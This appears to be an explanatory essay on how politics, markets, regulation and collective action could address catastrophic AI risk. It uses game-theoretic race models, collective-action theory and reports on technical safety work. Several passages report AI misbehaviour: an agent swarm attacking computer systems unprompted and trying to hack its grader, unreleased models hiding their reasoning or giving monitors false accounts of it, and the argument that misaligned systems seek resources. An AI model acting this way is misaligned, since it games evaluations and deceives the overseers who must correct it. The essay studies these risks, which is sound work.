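# Political and collective action on the risks of transformative technology

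## The question, the routes and the people involved

A transformative technology is one that could change society about as much as industrialisation did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main case today. The comparison comes from *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted a term broad enough to cover several kinds of system, and was writing for a philanthropic funder, now called Coefficient Giving, that was about to make AI risk one of its priorities.

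A technology on that scale could also cause a catastrophe, and people who agree about the danger often disagree about what to do about it. The main question is which arrangements could prevent such a catastrophe, and in particular whether the efforts of engineers and companies would be enough or whether it would also take laws, social movements and shared institutions.

In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about how to handle the risks of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged developers to improve their models more slowly and asked governments to help them coordinate. Huamani (2026) collected the reactions for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, said, "The market forces are already there — we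 don't need any new laws". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have reason to train their models safely, since they face significant liability if the models do harm. Sam Altman of OpenAI sided with Amodei.

Huang and Zuckerberg assume that a developer suffers enough from its own mistakes to take proper care. That is doubtful wherever there is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Even a company that wants to be careful may face a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would gain if all contributed. The Chinese business journalist Lü (吕, 2026), in *保安全还是保速度？* ("Safety or speed?"), describes the slowdown debate in these terms, writing that safety could improve greatly if every developer slowed down, but that if only some do, their rivals may keep going.

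### What AI can do, and what people fear

In four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei said this was the main reason progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in the first days of December the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

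Developers do not fully control these systems. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the grader that evaluated their performance. The incident, named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. This is one executive's fear, and he offers no calculation to support it. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

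People fear four main kinds of harm. Two of these are misuse, above all for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument for the fear of losing control. As AI systems become more capable, they become better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision. Developers cannot reliably specify those goals, and systems have already learned to chase a badly chosen reward or to pursue the wrong aim in a new setting. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with the wrong goal has reason to acquire them at human expense. At the extreme, this would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked share prospectus,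 according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The other two harms could happen even if AI works exactly as its owners want. It could concentrate power in a few companies or governments and put large numbers of people out of work.

### The routes

A technical fix is an engineering solution that removes a danger without changing laws, institutions or behaviour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one such fix, data filtering, in which developers delete dangerous information from a model's training data so that the model never learns it.

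Private ordering means rules that private parties make and enforce, such as company commitments, contracts, insurance terms and industry standards. One example is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The most prominent recent case is a one-page accord hosted by the White House, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", Basu reported, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) more accurately calls it voluntary.

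State regulation means rules that a government makes and enforces on companies, whether or not they agree. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US, the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is one of three serious federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues described on 4 December 2026, none of which is yet law. The other two would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. This makes them similar to a regulatory market, in which government sets the required outcome and licenses competing private bodies to regulate companies towards it. None of the three would preempt (override) stronger state laws.

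Lobbying and election spending are ways to influence the people who write such rules. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million around the 2026 US midterm elections, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Lobbying is the classic inside strategy, which seeks influence through experts and officials, while an outside strategy relies on public pressure.

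Protest is the most obvious outside strategy. In March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race rallied at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. A protest that changes nobody's mind may still raise an issue's salience, which is how important the issue is to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take.

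AI companies need staff, land and electricity, which gives workers and local communities a different kind of leverage. Employees can refuse work or organise, and towns can refuse building permission. According to Gage, voters opposed data centres, the large buildings that house AI hardware, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten American states in November 2026.

Agreements between states are the only route that reaches developers in rival countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). They also arranged a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in ChinaTechNews staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). These steps fall some way short of an agreement to limit development.

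### The people involved

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They are political actors as well as potential subjects of regulation, and they do not act as a bloc. Anthropic has financed one network of super PACs, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has financed an opposing one. Governments do not follow a single policy either. Lü reports that Trump has openly opposed limits on the speed of AI development. But a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues consider the administration's current practice to be, in effect, a licensing regime.

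The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work mainly on catastrophic risk from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the word "safety" should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and economic harm. They think the label matters politically because it helps determine whom policymakers treat as experts. They concede that people in the field often talk and act as if safety concerned only catastrophes from future systems.

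Many in that community have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. EA provided money and talent for early AI safety research, and the two communities still share donors and conferences, though plenty of people belong to only one. A long-standing objection to EA, known as the institutional critique, is that effective altruists neglect change in political and economic institutions. Transformer makes a similar complaint about AI safety, whose leading figures for years preferred closed-door meetings to public argument.

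Other campaigners start from harms that people already feel, such as lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and data centres near schools. Gage sorts American AI politics into six factions. One, which she calls AI Populists, includes teachers' unions and tech workers who believe the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Candidates who raise such concerns can win high office. Newton (2026) recounts in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after campaigning for an immediate halt to new data centres.

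Others think regulation is the greater danger. The investors and executives whom Gage groups as the Tech Right believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should preempt state laws. The computer scientist Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He doubts the catastrophic scenarios and, in Lü's account, worries that talk of safety will lead to limits on open models and on competition.

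Which route people prefer depends largely on which harms they fear most. Someone who mainly fears misuse may be content with better safeguards inside the companies. Those safeguards don't protect jobs, so someone who mainly fears unemployment has more reason to turn to a union or the ballot. Anyone chiefly worried about concentrated power will distrust private ordering. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Worry about concentrated power can also count against state licensing, because it gives power to whoever holds office.

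Even people who rank loss of control as the top risk disagree about strategy. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one split, between advocates who want to persuade developers to stop advancing their models' capabilities and advocates who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. Another disagreement is about allies. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk to please everyone else. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replied in effect that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money without constituencies of their own. Either could cite a poll, reported by Transformer, in which existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns.

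### Four tests

The question for each route is whether it changes what developers do. A signature or a speech does not yet do that. Admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's safety practices with the access of an employee, would be a change in conduct if the evaluators could see and report what matters. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit them, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported two months later that Anthropic had begun working with some. This is the company's account of its own behaviour, so it is early evidence at best.

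The White House accord does poorly at binding those who do not volunteer. All six signatories are American, and the accord is only morally binding, so breaking it carries no penalty. Meta and Nvidia signed about two weeks after their chief executives spoke against a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that the accord required little of them. Amodei himself called it only "a start". In November he went on to propose legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, although he still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

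Another test of a route is whether it acts in time. Law tends to bind more firmly than a promise but to take effect later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress had passed the draft the week it appeared, most of it would not apply until mid-2028. The danger Amodei described in September would come in 2027. He may well be wrong about the date, but it is risky to rely on a route that works only if AI development happens to slow down.

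Political and collective action on technological risks can itself do harm. Delaying a technology can hurt people it would have helped. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Strict standards may also favour large companies that can afford to comply over start-ups and universities; Lü reports this as a main reason for suspicion of Anthropic's proposals. Protest also carries a risk of violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had written about existential risk from AI and had posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Scholars of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderates.

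How much weight such damage deserves depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether a slowdown could be reversed. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little, and that a society that stopped AI development would very probably restart it. Both judgments favour strong measures, even clumsy ones. A reader who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or who expects a halt to become permanent, can accept the facts in Grace's argument and still reject its conclusion.

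## Why competing developers may provide too little safety

A lower risk of catastrophe is what economists call a public good. No one can be excluded from it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. If one frontier AI developer spends a billion dollars on making loss of control less likely, its rivals and the public also become safer without paying. Much safety research also benefits rivals, because they can copy published methods for free. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these spillovers and the large upfront cost of safety research among the reasons AI companies will do too little of it.

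Accidents are an externality because much of the damage falls on outsiders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall over 8,000 vehicles. Failing brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who bought the car. With AI, the outsiders may include future generations, who cannot boycott or sue the developer.

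So a company that cared only about profit would buy too little safety even if it had no competitors. Competition makes this worse.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be cautious or fast. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that developer.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
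| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being cautious. Going fast is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to be cautious don't solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does best by breaking its own.

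A penalty solves this problem. Suppose a developer that goes fast must pay a fine of f. It then gets 4 − f if its rival is cautious and 2 − f if its rival is also fast. Once f is above 1, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers are then cautious, so neither pays the fine and each gets 3 instead of 2. A selfish developer could therefore sensibly ask a government to regulate it, provided the rules also bound its rival.

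Suppose instead that there is no fine and that a lone fast developer gets only 2, perhaps because customers avoid a reckless product or because a disaster would ruin the winner as well. Against a cautious rival, a developer now gets 3 by being cautious and 2 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by being fast. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and both developers prefer the cautious one.

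In this game, both developers will choose caution if each trusts the other enough. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, A expects 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from caution and 2 from speed. Caution is better for A when p is above one half, and verification can give A that much confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 1 + 2p from caution and 2 + 2p from speed, so speed is better however much A trusts B.

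Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that companies and governments can change the payoffs so that cooperation becomes rational. Besides trust, they list four things that help: a bigger reward when everyone is cautious, a smaller loss for a cautious company whose rival races, a smaller gain for a company that races alone, and a worse result when everyone races. They add that cooperation is easier because developers interact repeatedly, so a company that cheats today can expect retaliation later.

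*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple test of whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Suppose winning the race is worth W, a catastrophe is worth −D, a pause by everyone is worth zero, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability p. A developer that builds while others pause expects (1 − p)W − pD. If p is greater than W/(W + D), this is negative and the race is an assurance game. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how much a developer would hate to lose the race.

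Each developer, however, uses its own estimates. One commenter on the essay observed that an executive who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may place a very high value on winning. Developers can also disagree about p. If the threshold is 10%, a company that puts the risk at 2% will race regardless of what others do. A company that puts it at 20% would rather pause with its rivals. But once it expects the first company to race, it does best to race too, so one confident developer is enough to prevent a joint pause.

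Some executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed that this would be better (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### A race between many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

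A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When µ is large, even a team that drops every precaution gains little advantage.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss at the equilibrium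 safety level, s = µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know only their own capability x and where everybody knows everything, including the leader's margin Δ over the second-best team.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
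| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

With µ = 1, the formulas give these disaster probabilities:

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

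Greater enmity between teams increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. However, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, when the importance of skill (µ) is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

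Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut corners. But this result assumes that every team chooses its safety level once and can't react afterwards. That assumption doesn't fit AI companies well, so the result is a weak argument against making them reveal their progress.

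### Developers that can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is.

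If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety, so they face no dilemma, and only outsiders lose. If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Self-interest can therefore restrain developers only if the danger to their own profits is large enough.

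In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds, so in the middle range pacing lasts only if that delay is short. This finding is the opposite of the 2013 result because the model lets firms retaliate. Since real developers revise their plans all the time, this model is the better guide to policy. It also gives embedded evaluators a purpose beyond checking safety, because they could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their word.

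More transparency does not always improve safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

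More competitors generally make the problem worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms put less of those resources into safety and more into speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two motives for haste: each of N labs counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each wants to win a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers total risk by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Labs under a common rule would accept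 the delay for a reduction of r. In Gan's example with three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month for racing labs and 0.25% for labs under a common rule. Racing takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, while the common rule that is best for the labs themselves takes 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%.

Gan borrows the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. In the model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs race harder in response. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. Gan concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

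Real developers decide how much safety research to do, but some of these models leave out this important choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. The same is true of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players such as the US and China. Gan fixes the share of computing power that each lab devotes to safety.

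### Who can organise

Somebody has to push for a rule that would get developers out of this trap. Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why the group with the most to gain in total may not do so. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion, six times what the companies would lose. But no citizen will spend a week campaigning for $10, especially since the rule would equally protect people who didn't campaign. Each company, by contrast, has $100 million at stake and only four others to organize with.

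Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or some individual reward for joining. Small groups can act together more easily because each member's contribution makes a visible difference. Sometimes one member gains so much that it contributes most of what is needed while the others free-ride. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in a later encyclopaedia entry, *collective action* (2008).

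Frontier AI developers are a small group with a lot at stake, while the public is large and scattered. Olson's theory therefore predicts that the industry will have more political influence than its share of the population would suggest. It also helps explain why opposition to data centres is so effective, since the neighbours of a building site are few and have much to lose. Large groups can still succeed under the theory, but Econlib, an online economics library, stresses that their organisers have to make it worthwhile for people to join.

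Being a small group could also help developers organise for safety. However, they would have reason to provide only as much safety as serves their own interests, and would still ignore the harm to everyone else.

*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) gives more grounds for hope. It reports that people who share a resource that each is tempted to overuse, such as a forest or an irrigation system, often govern it well without the state. In laboratory experiments, merely letting participants talk to each other reduced overharvesting, although standard game theory predicts that it would not. Field studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

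Self-governance tends to last when it is clear who belongs to the group and what they share, the rules suit local circumstances, and the people bound by the rules help to make them. Members of these groups watch each other's conduct, punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily, and have an easy way to settle disputes. Governments accept their right to organise. Where the resource is large, small groups work within larger ones.

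AI companies meet some of these conditions. There are few of them, they know each other, and some have begun to admit outside monitors. But foreign rivals and publishers of open models can stay out of any agreement the leading American companies make. The White House accord has no penalties, and a pact to slow down might look like collusion, which competition law prohibits. The public would bear most of the harm but has no part in making the rules. Villagers who overuse a canal can adjust their rules after a bad season, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, and no institutional design can change that. Ostrom's findings therefore support industry self-government for frequent, recoverable failures more than for the largest risks.

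### Evidence from players, customers and other industries

Experiments can partly test whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but each one raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which put language models through the same game, notes that the unsafe choice is always better within any single round and that its disadvantage comes later.

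The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to make them choose it. These patterns come from exploratory analysis of 338 people playing a simple game, so they are suggestive at best. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, so the study tested competition without the externality. Still, the assurance game assumes that players copy each other, and such players can settle on caution as well as on speed.

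A more basic doubt is whether coming first is worth as much as developers assume. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, a developer that races alone gains less, and much of the pressure to race disappears.

Customers might also reward caution. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever strategy has been doing well. Suppose a developer earns 4 from each sale and safety costs it 1. With no penalties, the developer earns 4 a round by selling an unsafe product to a customer who never checks, and 3 by selling a safe one. A customer who checks every time and leaves after one bad experience buys the unsafe product only once in ten rounds, so the developer averages 0.4 a round from it, while a safe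 product still earns 3.

But checking also costs money. Once most products are safe, customers gain nothing by paying to check, so they stop, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI lasts only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety and customers can still afford to check occasionally. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that safe development required users to base their trust on how effective regulators were.

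Customers of frontier AI are badly placed to check whether it is safe. According to Askell and colleagues, even developers struggle to measure a complex model's safety, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor test if the failure could be irreversible. Customers also mainly pay for their own protection. Trout argues that markets discipline companies better for accidents that hurt buyers than for those that hurt strangers. So Huang's claim that market forces are enough is more plausible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice than for one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

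Developers also have reason to be careful because they share a reputation. Trout considers how an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would affect the whole industry. Every developer would suffer from a rival's disaster, so each has an interest in how the others behave. But the industry's good reputation is a public good, so a company can benefit from it while cutting corners.

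The nuclear and chemical industries tried to deal with this by regulating themselves. American nuclear operators have an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

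## How far technical fixes can go without institutions

Developers skimp on safety because it takes time and money. If engineers could make it quick and nearly free, developers would gain little by skipping it, and nobody would need to legislate or negotiate. People hoped to solve social problems through engineering long before modern AI. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018).

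Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard to solve because many people must be persuaded to act differently. Engineering projects need far fewer decisions. For instance, taking the contraceptive pill requires motivation every day, while choosing an intrauterine device requires only one decision. Weinberg also praised the campaigner Ralph Nader for observing that safer cars would cut traffic deaths sooner than lessons in careful driving.

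Weinberg knew that some fixes do not address the cause of a problem. In 1965, police brutality set off six days of riots in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. Technology and Society's *Book Review* of Johnston's work recounts that Weinberg then wrote to the White House to propose air conditioners for slum dwellers, since riots usually happened in hot weather. A year later he listed the idea among the "really fanciful" fixes. He conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and concluded that technology could give social engineering more time but would never replace it.

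Even his car example depended on politics. In September 1966, three months before his essay appeared, the United States passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Drivers could keep their habits, but manufacturers had to meet the standards.

### The case for engineering first

Some AI safety methods pay for themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes models better behaved and more useful. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, think such techniques were arguably crucial to AI's commercial success. No law made companies use them. Developers still sell good behaviour as a feature. On the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presents the model as the one most aligned with human values and says customers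 can therefore delegate work to it with more confidence.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different case for engineering in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as cleaner indoor air against pandemics and more secure software against hackers. Anyone can build these without the consent of AI companies. Good air filters make a hospital safer whether a pathogen is natural or was made by a terrorist with a chatbot's help. The programme also appeals to people who fear concentrated power, because it needs no authority to decide who may train a model.

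But defensive technology is often a public good, and Buterin accepts that it needs public-goods funding. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he discussed legal liability for AI harms. If liability proved too weak, he favoured controls on AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Such controls would need a very strong institution to enforce them.

### From a method to a safer world

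For a safety method to prevent a catastrophe, researchers have to find it and make it work on stronger models, and someone has to verify that it does. Then every developer whose models could do grave damage has to adopt it, and keep using it even when dropping it would give them a competitive advantage. Finding the method and making it work on stronger models are technical problems. Verification is only partly technical, because the people checking also need access and the freedom to report bad news. Whether developers adopt the method and keep using it depends on incentives and rules.

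Since every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded (an invented figure), the whole chain would succeed 33% of the time. If research made the first three steps certain, that would rise to 64%. Raising it further would require a method so cheap or so useful that developers adopted it anyway.

AI now helps researchers look for ways to fix faults in AI models, at least faults that they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip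 and received a score based on three to five tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's results on every test to score above zero. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

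It is less clear whether such methods will work on much stronger models. Chen and colleagues had one Claude model, Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of a more capable one, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. But Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the audit covered only the same ten faults. The researchers also did not test whether the gains from their methods survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that safety could improve more slowly than capability, since some faults may show up only when an agent works for days.

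In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Insiders disagree about whether more research can solve this, and some want to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and offer no measurements, but the company statements that Mills quotes do not dispute their claims. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

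Both reports can be true. Chen and colleagues studied faults that already have tests, mostly in models small enough to retrain in half an hour. The employees worry about models that can recognise a test and may behave differently outside it.

### Who checks the work

Good test results are weak evidence about the most capable models. Six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that many researchers therefore want to examine a model's internal computations as well as its behaviour. Others work on "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In one version, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges the debate.

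If AI systems do the safety research, people also have to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this research could fail even without sabotage by the AI. Much safety research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to mark right or wrong. Agents may make systematic errors on these questions that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and developers would then release a dangerous model that they believed was safe.

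Some evidence suggests that AI judgment is weak on this kind of question. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for safety research and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated figure for another human was 77%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model might be guessing. By that estimate, human experts would also disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs, even though Baig and colleagues kept only those on which researchers felt confident after discussion and saw a clear difference in quality.

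AI systems show a similar weakness in research more generally. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. In blind reviews, experts judged the AI proposals nearly as well presented as the human work but much less likely to succeed. Agents can make progress towards a target that someone else has chosen, but there is little evidence yet that they can choose the right target themselves.

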